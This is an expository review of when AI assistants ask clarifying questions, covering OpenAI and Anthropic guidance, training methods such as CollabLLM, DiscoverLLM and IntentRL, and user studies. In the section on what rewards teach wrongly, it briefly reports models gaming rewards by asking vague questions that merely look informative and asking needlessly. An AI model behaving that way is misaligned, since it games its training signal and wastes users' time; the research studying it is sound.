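AI companies can't give their assistants a reliable value of p for every request, so they write general rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists misunderstanding a task among the main risks, and gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

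This is close to the value rule. An action is sensitive to an assumption if a wrong guess would have serious consequences, so the assistant has to consider L as well as its own uncertainty. But the wording doesn't specify a threshold, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

OpenAI has since revised the document, adding principles for users under 18 in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025) and publishing a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The new version lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old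 one in philosophy and practice. By his account, a model should respond to an ambiguous question by covering all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with users if it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

The new version also limits how far an assistant may go in guessing. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the assistant may point out that they could regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. A high p therefore doesn't always entitle the assistant to act. Even if it is 90% sure the user will regret sending the email, the user still decides whether to send it.

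### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, which are instructions the model receives before each conversation. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes a section on acting and clarifying that Anthropic added in April 2026. According to this section, when minor details are missing, people usually want Claude to "make a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as a calendar or web search might supply the information, Claude should try that before asking.

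These instructions agree with the value rule at both extremes. A minor detail has a low L, so it isn't worth a question. When an attachment is missing, p is close to zero and any attempt would be useless. The advice on tools is also sound, because a calendar can settle the travel dates without taking the user's time. But the passage gives little guidance on areas in between, such as the traveller's interests. An assistant can write an itinerary without knowing them, so they aren't essential, but it would be hard to call them a minor detail.

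Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a shorter general rule for a later model. The July, October and November 2026 versions all tell Claude to avoid asking more than one question per response and to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. For the Japan trip, Claude would presumably offer a plan and then ask about interests. It would have to assume a budget or ask about it in another turn. That is a reasonable tradeoff when turns are quick, but a poor one when f is high.

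The November version makes an exception to the general rule when a guess could do serious harm. If a user asks about over-the-counter medicine for a child and gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. According to the prompt, the dose depends on the child's weight and the specific product, and a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. The value rule gives the same result, because L is very large and a parent can usually answer in seconds. The value rule also supports asking for both facts at once, despite the general preference for one question.

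The parent's answer removes the uncertainty about the child but not about the medicine, so Claude should then look up the product's label and report the dose listed for that age and weight. If it can't find the label, it should refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor, and should not give a figure from memory. These instructions don't apply to healthcare professionals asking as part of their work, and if a doctor has prescribed the medicine, Claude defers to the prescription label. Anthropic added this guidance between the July and October versions.

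The November version treats questions about voting differently. When a user wants help deciding how to vote but hasn't shared any views, it tells Claude to give a short, neutral rundown first and then ask what matters most to them. The rundown is useful whatever the user's views are, so giving it before asking has little downside. The prompt also tells Claude to leave the choice to the voter and not assume a vote from their party or other characteristics, though such a guess might often be right.

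The prompt also restricts guesses about content directed at a minor. Claude must not assume anything that makes such a request seem safer than it is, such as that the user is also a minor.

Questions can also do harm. In the October and November versions, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid asking safety assessment questions if it suspects the user is having a mental health crisis. Claude can instead express its concern directly and offer resources. Considering only the time a question takes to answer would miss this harm.

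### Objections to attempting first

The simplest objection to attempting an answer first is that it can waste the user's time. A model can write a ten-day itinerary in seconds, but the traveller may need several minutes to read it and realise that it doesn't match their interests. One question about those interests would have avoided that. If the assistant puts the question at the end, the traveller also has to read past the wrong plan to reach it.

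Peng and colleagues argued that a first attempt may also narrow what the user considers. A traveller who gets a well-made plan for Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka may adjust the hotels and never consider the mountains. The plan would then look successful, because the user corrected nothing important.

An assistant that attempts an answer first must also judge which details are minor, and it may misjudge them for the same reason it guesses wrongly. If it doesn't consider that a traveller might have a severe allergy, it won't ask about allergies or state an assumption about them.

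There are also good arguments for attempting an answer first. A user with unformed intent, like Kim and colleagues' simulated user, may be unable to answer an open question but able to react to a draft. Many requests have an obvious reading, and a question only delays the answer. Correcting a wrong guess also often takes little effort.

In one version of REVOIR's test with ambiguous questions, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer instead of having to accept it. REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible, while the other methods needed more of both.

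But those conditions favoured attempting first, because the questions were factual and the simulated user knew what it had meant and could correct any answer that missed it. In the terms used above, q was high and r was low. A first-time visitor checking a two-week itinerary is in a much weaker position, and the evidence does little to show whether they would catch a bad assumption.

A shorter attempt avoids some of these problems. Instead of writing a full itinerary, the assistant could describe a trip in three lines, such as a week of food and temples in Tokyo and Kyoto for about £2,000, and ask whether that is the right sort of thing. The traveller gets something to react to and can reject it in seconds. Taylor's librarians did much the same when they brought back a sample partway through an interview.

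An assistant should attempt an answer without asking only if the attempt can be undone. For example, it can guess the hotel standard in a draft itinerary, which the traveller can throw away, but it should confirm the standard before paying for a non-refundable booking.

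## Training a model to ask

Developers can instruct an assistant when to ask, but habits the model learned in training can work against those instructions. Su and Cardie found that models often answer an ambiguous question directly even though they can recognise the ambiguity. One explanation is that the usual training method rewards a good guess but gives little credit for a good question.

### Why preference training favours guessing

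Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two or more replies to the same request and say which they prefer. The developers then adjust the model to write more replies like the preferred ones.

Suppose a rater compares two replies to "Help me plan a trip to Japan." One is a ten-day itinerary, and the other asks how long the traveller has and what interests them. The rater might give the itinerary 6 out of 10 and the question 3, because the question hasn't produced anything yet. The traveller's answer might have led to an itinerary worth 9, but the rater never sees that itinerary, so training pushes the model towards guessing instead of asking.

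Herlihy, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland gave an early version of this explanation in their 2024 paper, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They add that raters have to guess what the user wanted, and may like long replies more than users do. They offer all this as conjecture, and did not test it by training models on different kinds of ratings.

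A language model classified more than 23% of 600 requests from public chat logs as missing an important detail. GPT-4 answered most of those requests without asking for it.

Their remedy changes the model's instructions without changing the model itself. The simple version is a fixed prompt telling the model to ask about important missing details and to answer if there are none. The other version uses past conversations and their ratings. For each new request, a program finds the five most similar past requests and checks which kind of response, such as answering directly or asking up to three questions, led to the best result. It then gives the model a prompt for that kind of response.

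In tests on recommendations, both versions matched simulated users' hidden preferences better than GPT-4's default behaviour when the request lacked important details. When nothing was missing, they did about as well as the default. A prompt that only told the model to consider whether it had enough information made little difference. The simulated users were always willing to answer, which Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic.

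### Scoring a reply by what follows

A more direct remedy is to rate a reply only after the conversation has continued. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, did this with factual questions that people had typed into Google. Many of the questions had several accepted answers, and for each answer they simulated a user who expected it.

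For every question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The simulated users responded to the clarifying questions, and the model then gave each user a final answer. Each clarifying question or direct answer was scored by the share of users who got the answer they expected. If a question has two readings, a direct answer can satisfy only one of two users and scores 0.5, while a clarifying question that separates the readings can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

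Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on these preferences. For comparison, they used an existing rating model, built from 3.8 million judgments of single replies, to rank the same clarifying questions. The table gives a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of accepted answers it found.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
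|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on single-reply ratings helped one model a little and barely changed the other two, while training on outcomes helped all three. This is good evidence that people's ratings of single replies are a poor guide to which questions are useful. It is less direct evidence that such ratings make models guess instead of asking, because both methods only compared clarifying questions with each other.

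Asking also helped when the original question had just one accepted answer, which is suspicious. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies may have contained hints.

The last row shows how hard it is to learn when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56% of the test questions, close to the 60% that people had labelled ambiguous. But its choices agreed with those labels only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. Some of the disagreement may be sensible, since asking doesn't help if the model can't use the reply.

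Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. To score a possible reply, they simulated three continuations of up to two further turns each and averaged the results. The score for a conversation was

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, λ sets the penalty for length, and another language model judges interactivity. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. A reply that also removed common words without being asked to looked more helpful than a reply that asked about the user's preferences. Once the score included the following turns, the question came out well ahead.

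Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on document editing, programming and mathematics. In simulated conversations, the trained model's task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the best untrained version. These are relative gains from a low base. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the original model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", but CollabLLM also asked at least one person to repeat information. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the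 study can't show how CollabLLM would suit someone who wanted one quick draft.

### Training for wishes that form along the way

CollabLLM's simulated user has a finished document in mind and can describe it when asked. Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM for unformed intent, using the simulated user described earlier, whose wishes become specific only during the conversation. They built its wishes from a finished piece of work, such as a story:

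1. A language model lists the specific requirements that the story meets, such as including a tabby cat.
2. It makes the list more general in stages, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat", then "pet", then "animal".
3. It arranges the wishes into trees, with general wishes at the top. Each tree covers one aspect, such as subject or tone, which makes it close to an area.
4. It writes an opening request from some of the wishes at the top.

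A typical story, article or drawing produced about 27 wishes in five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked 314 pairs of linked wishes and judged that the wishes in 86% of them concerned the same aspect. In 85% of those pairs, the lower wish was meaningfully more specific.

The simulated user discovers a wish when the assistant asks about it or includes it in a draft, but near misses also count. If the user would like a cat and the draft has a dog, the dog adds 0.25 towards a threshold set at random between 0 and 1. When the total reaches the threshold, the wish moves one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. While a wish is emerging, the user can only hint at it, perhaps by suggesting a smaller animal.

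The reward for each reply is

reward = wishes newly discovered − min(0.001 × tokens over the limit, 1)

A reply that uncovers two wishes and runs 400 tokens over the limit scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A draft or a set of options can score as high as a question, so this reward doesn't favour asking over other kinds of reply.

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had two OpenAI models reply at every turn of a five-turn conversation, and continued with whichever reply scored higher. They did this for 500 pieces each of creative writing, technical writing and drawing. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate the higher-scoring replies and to prefer them to the lower-scoring ones. They also trained Qwen in live conversations with the simulated user, favouring replies that scored above the average of several attempts.

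The table gives the percentage of wishes discovered, leaving out those that every model or no model uncovered.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, prompted to help users explore | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM (also Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM (Llama) | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
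| Qwen, prompted to help users explore | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| DiscoverLLM (Qwen, with live practice) | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

DiscoverLLM did best in five of the six comparisons. CollabLLM did poorly because it mostly asked questions the simulated user couldn't answer, while prompted Qwen did better by offering concrete options. These results are partly due to how Kim and colleagues built the simulated user. But DiscoverLLM also beat CollabLLM on a version of CollabLLM's own document-editing test, where users know what they want from the start.

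Discovering more wishes didn't always lead to a better result. In creative writing, the trained Llama's final drafts satisfied 28.4% of the detailed wishes, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. Results on unfamiliar tasks depended on the training method. On ten travel plans, untrained Llama discovered 57.8% of the wishes, the trained version in the table discovered 54.7%, and a version trained only on winning and losing pairs discovered 63.2%.

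In the study with 75 crowdworkers, 84% of those who used DiscoverLLM rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for untrained Qwen and 72% for prompted Qwen. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. DiscoverLLM did reach higher ratings earlier in the conversation, and some users felt that it "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming or complained that it changed too much. The study did not include CollabLLM, so it can't show which of the two people prefer.

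Kim and colleagues also checked whether real people behave like their simulated user, which never abandons a wish. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real change of mind. People might change their minds more often over a holiday that costs thousands of pounds than over a short poem.

### Asking before a long research task

Other researchers have trained models for narrower work. CLARITI, for example, asks about software tasks. *IntentRL* trains an agent to question the user before a separate deep research agent starts work. A wrong guess about what the user wants can waste the research, which can take 30 minutes.

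The training material came from 50 detailed research requests, each with a rubric for grading the report. A language model shortened each request and recorded what it had removed. It also picked out rubric requirements that depend on the user's preferences and that no search could settle. Another model turned these unstated wishes into a graph of questions with answer options.

In a published example graph about companies' work on artificial intelligence, the user chooses between the firms' external activities and their internal strategy. A user who picks internal strategy is then asked to choose between strategic direction and staff training. Most questions in this graph have two options. By following different answers through the 50 graphs, the researchers produced 371 paths and 2,347 turns of conversation.

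The reward for a question without faults is

reward = 2 × similarity + format

Similarity measures how close the question is in meaning to the nearest wish the agent should ask about. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two, and 0 for more than two. A single question with a similarity of 0.8 therefore earns 2.6. In the later stage of training, penalties replace the similarity score if the agent repeats itself, strays from the subject or restates the request. A single question that repeats an earlier one scores −3, and further repeats score even lower.

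The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the prepared conversations. It asked good opening questions but later repeated itself, even after the user objected. So the researchers had it talk to a simulated user, mixed those conversations with the prepared ones, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture.

They then placed the agent in front of four commercial research agents. The table gives overall report scores on 50 other tasks, again with shortened requests.

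| Research agent | No questions | Its own clarifier | Best other method | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 41.1 | 42.1 |

The test suited IntentRL because the hidden wishes came partly from the rubrics that graded the reports. With the original, detailed requests, the score rose only from 45.2 to 46.8. On a test of personalised research based on real people's profiles, IntentRL came first with all four agents, but it beat CollabLLM by only 0.05 to 0.23 points, on scores of about 6 or 7. These tests used simulated users to answer the questions, so they don't show whether real people would find the questions worth answering.

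IntentRL asked nine questions per task. Going from three questions to nine raised the share of hidden wishes it found from 14% to 27%, while the share of its questions that matched a wish fell from 43% to 36%. Reports were slightly worse with twelve questions than with nine. Nine questions may be reasonable before half an hour of research, but nearly two-thirds of them matched no wish, and because the user was simulated, the results don't show whether a real person would put up with that many.

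The reward measures whether a question resembles a hidden wish. Unlike CollabLLM's reward, it does not depend on whether the answer improved the result. It still worked better than having a language model judge the questions. With that method, the reports scored 39.7, hardly better than with no questions.

### What the rewards can teach wrongly

A model can learn to ask too often. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM only on programming, then tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to ask is as bad as asking needlessly, CollabLLM makes better choices than the original model only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

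CollabLLM's reward may encourage this, because its interactivity judge gives top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that interactivity scores are a poor guide to usefulness. In creative writing, a Llama version of DiscoverLLM trained only to imitate winning replies scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity but uncovered fewer of the user's wishes than the full version, which scored 33. The Qwen version trained by imitation kept offering options or asking questions when it should have settled on a draft.

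*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) found a similar problem in mathematics. Rewarding only helpfulness improved accuracy but made the model ask more questions than it needed to, so the final method also rewarded efficiency.

Rewards for information carry a related risk. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a model that keeps asking questions like "Could you tell me more?" because long replies look informative, even if they lack the one detail the task needs. Deng and colleagues guarded against this by having the simulated customer withhold details unless the question was specific.

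A model can also adapt to one simulated user's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent with each of two versions of a simulated user, one whose wording hardly varied and one whose wording varied more. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards in training but did worse when tested with other simulated users. Changing the simulated user is therefore a useful check. When Kim and colleagues tried two other language models as the simulated user and two changes to its rules, DiscoverLLM kept a lead of 6% to 9% over the best alternative. All of these users still followed the same basic theory of how wishes form, so testing with real people is still better.

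*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes an experiment in which researchers removed details from long descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by asking a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% when the model could ask one question per missing detail. The gain came from better questions rather than better guesses, since the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14% when they couldn't ask anything.

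Training did not teach the model when to stop asking questions. It was always given a fixed number of questions in training, and when the researchers let it decide how many to ask, it asked too few and recovered fewer details. Practising with simulated users who ran out of patience didn't help.

The researchers then showed 76 people photographs and had them request matching images, using the trained model in half the rounds and the untrained one in the rest. People could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained model, they got significantly closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is strong evidence that skill learned from a simulated user can carry over to real people. But the participants had the photograph in front of them and could answer almost any question about it, which is much easier than deciding what they want from a trip to Japan.

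## What questions do to user satisfaction

People can enjoy answering an assistant's questions without getting a better result. "Satisfaction" can mean liking the assistant, feeling understood, thinking well of the result, finding the exchange easy, or trusting the assistant. A traveller who answers three good questions about a trip to Japan may feel understood but find the itinerary no more useful than one written without any questions. A single rating, like the one in the CollabLLM study, can't separate these reactions. Studies that measured several of them found that questions tend to make people feel better understood but have a less consistent effect on how they rate the result. Questions can also make people check the result less carefully.

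### Feeling understood

*Is That Clear?*, a 2026 experiment, measured all five reactions. The researchers had 180 people each use a simulated assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, buying a smart lock, buying a car, planning a night in New York, renting a flat, and arranging dinner with friends. The assistant answered half of the participants immediately and asked the other half two questions before answering.

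Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the request left open. For example, the smart lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the open preference in two of the three parts, so its questions were organised by area. Each question offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback. The response had one paragraph per part. Each paragraph followed the participant's choice if the assistant had asked about that part, and otherwise used a random option.

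Participants gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Statement or measure | Without questions | With questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was satisfied with the assistant | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| It understood what mattered to me | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| I could communicate what mattered to me | 5.5 | 5.6 | No |
| It can produce plans like the one I wanted | 5.0 | 5.4 | No |
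| The response was useful | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Judging the response was mentally demanding | 3.8 | 3.6 | No |
| I needed to double-check the plans | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

The gains in satisfaction and feeling understood are only about half a point, and the gain in satisfaction barely reached statistical significance. Trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, yet 81% of the people who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. These two results may be compatible, since the first is about the assistant in general and the second is about a particular response. But people's own accounts of how questions affect them can't replace a comparison group.

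The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a response that fits. People who answered questions got paragraphs that matched their choices, and they asked for fewer changes based on personal taste (on 11% of responses, compared with 19%). Their higher satisfaction may have come partly from this better fit, which is what clarifying questions are supposed to achieve.

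Sayres and colleagues found a similar pattern when people asked about their own health. They ran four studies with 163 participants. The first compared an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering with one that answered immediately and then asked questions. Eight of ten people preferred the assistant that asked first, and some said it felt more like talking to a person or a doctor. In the second study, six people preferred the question-asking assistant, three preferred an ordinary one, and one had no preference. Those who preferred the ordinary assistant generally felt less need to narrow down their question and liked its comprehensive answers. The third study compared page layouts.

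In the fourth study, 130 people used both a question-asking assistant and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ordinary model Google had developed it from. They used each for at least three minutes, in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated their satisfaction with each, then compared the two directly.

| Measure | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Question-asking assistant higher | Question-asking assistant preferred |
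| Relevance of its questions | Question-asking assistant higher | Question-asking assistant preferred |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Question-asking assistant higher | Question-asking assistant preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Question-asking assistant higher | Question-asking assistant preferred |
| Efficiency | Question-asking assistant higher | Neutral |
| Ease of use | No difference reported | Neutral |
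| Help in achieving the goal | – | Neutral |
| Choice for a future question | – | Neutral |

The question-asking assistant matched or beat the ordinary assistant on every measure. It won four of the eight direct comparisons and tied the other four, including which assistant people would use next time. Its win on question relevance was easy because 90% of the ordinary assistant's first replies contained no question to judge.

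Conversations with the question-asking assistant were also longer, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. The difference came from people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms (5.0 turns compared with 3.3). Conversation length didn't differ significantly for other health topics. This may be because a diagnosis depends on details that people don't think to mention, whereas a question about a known treatment often needs no clarification.

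The question-asking assistant also used the two-column layout described earlier, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. The researchers didn't organise its questions by area. They also didn't measure whether its answers were medically better, and people may be poor judges of that.

### Satisfied users check less

In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered questions reported less need to double-check, and they did check less, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't answered questions. The gap was nearly as large for responses without mistakes (53 seconds compared with 76), so time spent dealing with mistakes doesn't fully explain it.

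People who had answered questions also accepted more responses unchanged (60% compared with 46%). They accepted more of the correct responses (76% compared with 61%), which is a benefit if it saves needless revision, but also more of the responses with mistakes (52% compared with 39%).

The researchers had planted these mistakes. Each participant saw one correct response and two that each broke one of the fixed requirements. A mistake was "adjacent" if it was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, a participant might say that they wanted to install the lock themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, even though the fixed requirement was to have it in place within one.

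| What people did with a flawed response | No questions | Mistake in a part the assistant asked about | Mistake in a part it didn't ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it unchanged | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Named the mistake when requesting changes | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Later said they had noticed the mistake | 50% | 37% | 43% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more mistakes than people who hadn't answered any, mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about. In the other parts, they spotted mistakes nearly as well. Some mistakes were probably easier to spot than others, but that can't explain the pattern, because each mistake appeared equally often in parts the assistant had asked about and parts it hadn't.

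It is less clear whether questions made people overlook mistakes or just made them less inclined to object. Among people who had answered questions, the difference in naming mistakes (23% compared with 37%) was statistically significant, but the difference in later reporting that they had noticed them was not. The groups with and without questions didn't differ significantly on either measure. In 24% of the cases where people said they had noticed a mistake, they had still left the flawed paragraph unchanged.

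The researchers offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, so users see no point in rechecking it. Or users may skim a paragraph that follows their own choice because it looks well considered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The random options may also have made users look more closely at the part the assistant hadn't asked about, because they were more likely to dislike its content.

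The participants were also making imaginary decisions, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money. But the requirements stayed on the screen throughout, so these mistakes were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources.

Asking a question therefore has a drawback that the earlier calculations left out. The assistant is more likely to get the user's preference right, but the user may be less likely to notice another mistake in the same part of the answer. For example, suppose a traveller has said they need step-free access, and the assistant asks whether they prefer a hotel or a ryokan. They may be so pleased with the ryokan that they don't notice it has stairs.

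The researchers suggest that assistants should do extra checks on the parts of an answer that they asked the user about. An assistant could also show which requirements it has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. Marking a whole topic as "covered" could make matters worse, because people may think they have nothing left to check.

### Whether people prefer the result

In a pilot study for *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix's 2024 dissertation at the University of Hawaii, eight people asked for documents such as letters. A language model asked each person three questions, then wrote one version using the answers and another using only the original request. Across 14 pairs, people's average ratings of the two versions were nearly identical. Even so, most didn't find the questions annoying, and they felt the model was more engaged with their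 request.

The ratings may have missed a real difference. Several people gave both versions the same score but said they preferred the one based on their answers, and some said they would have rated the first document lower if they had already seen the second. Others liked the ordinary version because it contained ideas they hadn't supplied, whereas the version based on their answers sometimes repeated their own words. They also saw little point in being asked for details they could fill in afterwards, such as the name of their organisation.

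For the full study, Tix showed the documents side by side and changed the instructions to encourage more thought-provoking questions. The model first listed what was ambiguous in the request, what deserved more thought and what the user might not have considered. It then wrote questions about the three most important items. This is close to dividing a request into areas, but the study didn't include a version that wrote questions without first making a list.

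In this study, 65 people judged 71 pairs of documents. They preferred the version based on their answers in 41 cases and the ordinary version in 25, and had no preference in five. When asked which was more useful as it stood, they chose the version based on their answers 40 times and the ordinary version 22 times. Both differences were statistically significant.

The advantage shrank when people could revise the documents with up to three further instructions. They did so for 36 pairs, and then preferred the version based on their answers by 18 to 13. The two versions were almost level on usefulness, at 13 to 12. Neither difference was significant. This gives some support for attempting an answer first, since a few corrections seemed to make up for the missing questions. But everyone had answered the questions before revising either document, so the questions may have given them ideas for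 their corrections.

The results also depended on the model. With GPT-4, people still significantly preferred the version based on their answers, even after revising both versions. With GPT-3.5 and an early version of Gemini, they leaned towards the ordinary version. People found GPT-3.5's questions at least as thought-provoking as GPT-4's, so Tix suggests that GPT-4 was better at using the answers. All three models are now old, and current ones may use answers even better.

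A larger experiment tested whether people need questions or just a reminder of what to think about. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed they would like to see on the social network Bluesky. Half then wrote a second description, with instructions to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while using it, and what to avoid. The others answered a language model's questions about purpose, then topics, then qualities such as tone. Both groups had help organised by area, but only the interview questions adapted to what each person said.

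Each participant then compared the feed from their first description with the feed from the second step, without knowing which was which.

| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written description with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People showed a significant preference for the new feed after the interview, but not after the guidance. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. One person had asked for news about "my community". When the interviewer asked where that was, the person said northeast Ohio, and the resulting feed had more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

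This suggests that a list of areas is not enough if people have to work through it alone. Many participants who had only the guidance barely changed their descriptions and got two very similar feeds. But the interviewer also turned people's answers into a long specification that described good, acceptable and unwanted posts. Some of the improvement may have come from this specification rather than from the questions.

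Nearly three in ten people preferred their first feed to the one they got after the interview. Some found the new feed repetitive because the interview had narrowed it too far. One Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars, apparently because there were too few relevant posts and the added preferences diluted the main one. The interviewer hadn't checked which posts were available before asking people how specific they wanted to be. A travel assistant could make the same mistake by asking about ten details of the ideal hotel in a town that has only four.

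The interview also made people harder to please. People who had only the guidance rated the posts in their first feeds higher than interviewed people rated theirs, with about 1.36 times the odds of a higher rating, even though everyone had made those feeds in the same way. Popowski and colleagues think the interview led people to reflect on what they wanted. If so, a study that compares ratings between people who answered questions and people who didn't may underestimate how much the questions improved the result.

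### Time, workload and frustration

The feed interview took longer than writing a second description with guidance, and some people complained that the interviewer replied slowly. Yet on scales from 0 to 20, people in the interview group reported less time pressure (2.8 vs. 3.9) and less frustration (3.4 vs. 4.0). They also felt more successful (17.1 vs. 15.1). Mental demand and effort didn't differ reliably.

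These differences are small, and neither group found the task very frustrating. Most participants had no complaints about the guidance, but some struggled to decide what to write, and one felt "afraid that I was getting it wrong somehow". A question at least makes it clear what to write about next. The comparison was with another writing task, so the result may not apply to someone who types one line to an assistant and expects an answer.

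People in the other experiments also seldom found questions a burden. In *Is That Clear?*, only 17% of participants agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, and participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10. But they got only two questions per decision, each with two ready-made options. The researchers had chosen each question from three candidates by rating how much the answers would matter, so an assistant would not always ask questions this good.

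In the Hawaii study, participants had to write their answers. Of 65 people, 39 (60%) disagreed that it was annoying to answer questions after they had already explained what they wanted, and the rest were neutral or agreed. But 55 said they would answer questions if doing so led to better results, so their patience may depend on seeing a benefit. Three-quarters said the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. One would have found the questions valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself".

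Tix also noticed that regular AI users seemed less keen on the version based on their answers than occasional users were, especially after revising the documents. The groups were too small to establish this. Some participants were computer science students who received extra credit, and the rest had responded to online advertisements and posts. They had all agreed to spend time on the study, so they may have been more patient than someone in a hurry.

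### Poor questions and too many questions

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, an earlier study of web search, examined which questions people find useful. It analysed two collections of Bing's question panels, which people had labelled as good, fair or bad. Each panel asked a single question rather than a set covering different areas.

People preferred panels with three to five answers over those with only two. In one collection, they labelled 65% of panels with two answers as good, compared with 75% of those with three and about 85% of those with four or five. Questions were also more useful for short searches, which leave more unspecified. Longer questions did better than shorter ones.

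The researchers also concluded that specific questions work better than generic ones that only ask people to rephrase their request, but the evidence for this is weaker. "What would you like to know about…?" got 94% good labels in one collection and 75% in the other. But "What are you trying to do?", one of their examples of a less useful question, got no good labels in the first collection and only good labels in the second. The second collection had only 22 different questions, so a few unusual cases could easily change the result.

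The researchers also found that questions helped more when a search lacked details than when it could mean several things. The difference was clear in the first collection but smaller in the second. They suggest that one meaning often dominates, so most people gain little from a question about the others. This favours asking about areas, at least when the meaning of the request is fairly clear. However, the researchers sorted the searches automatically, and the labels measured how useful the questions seemed, not whether people found what they wanted.

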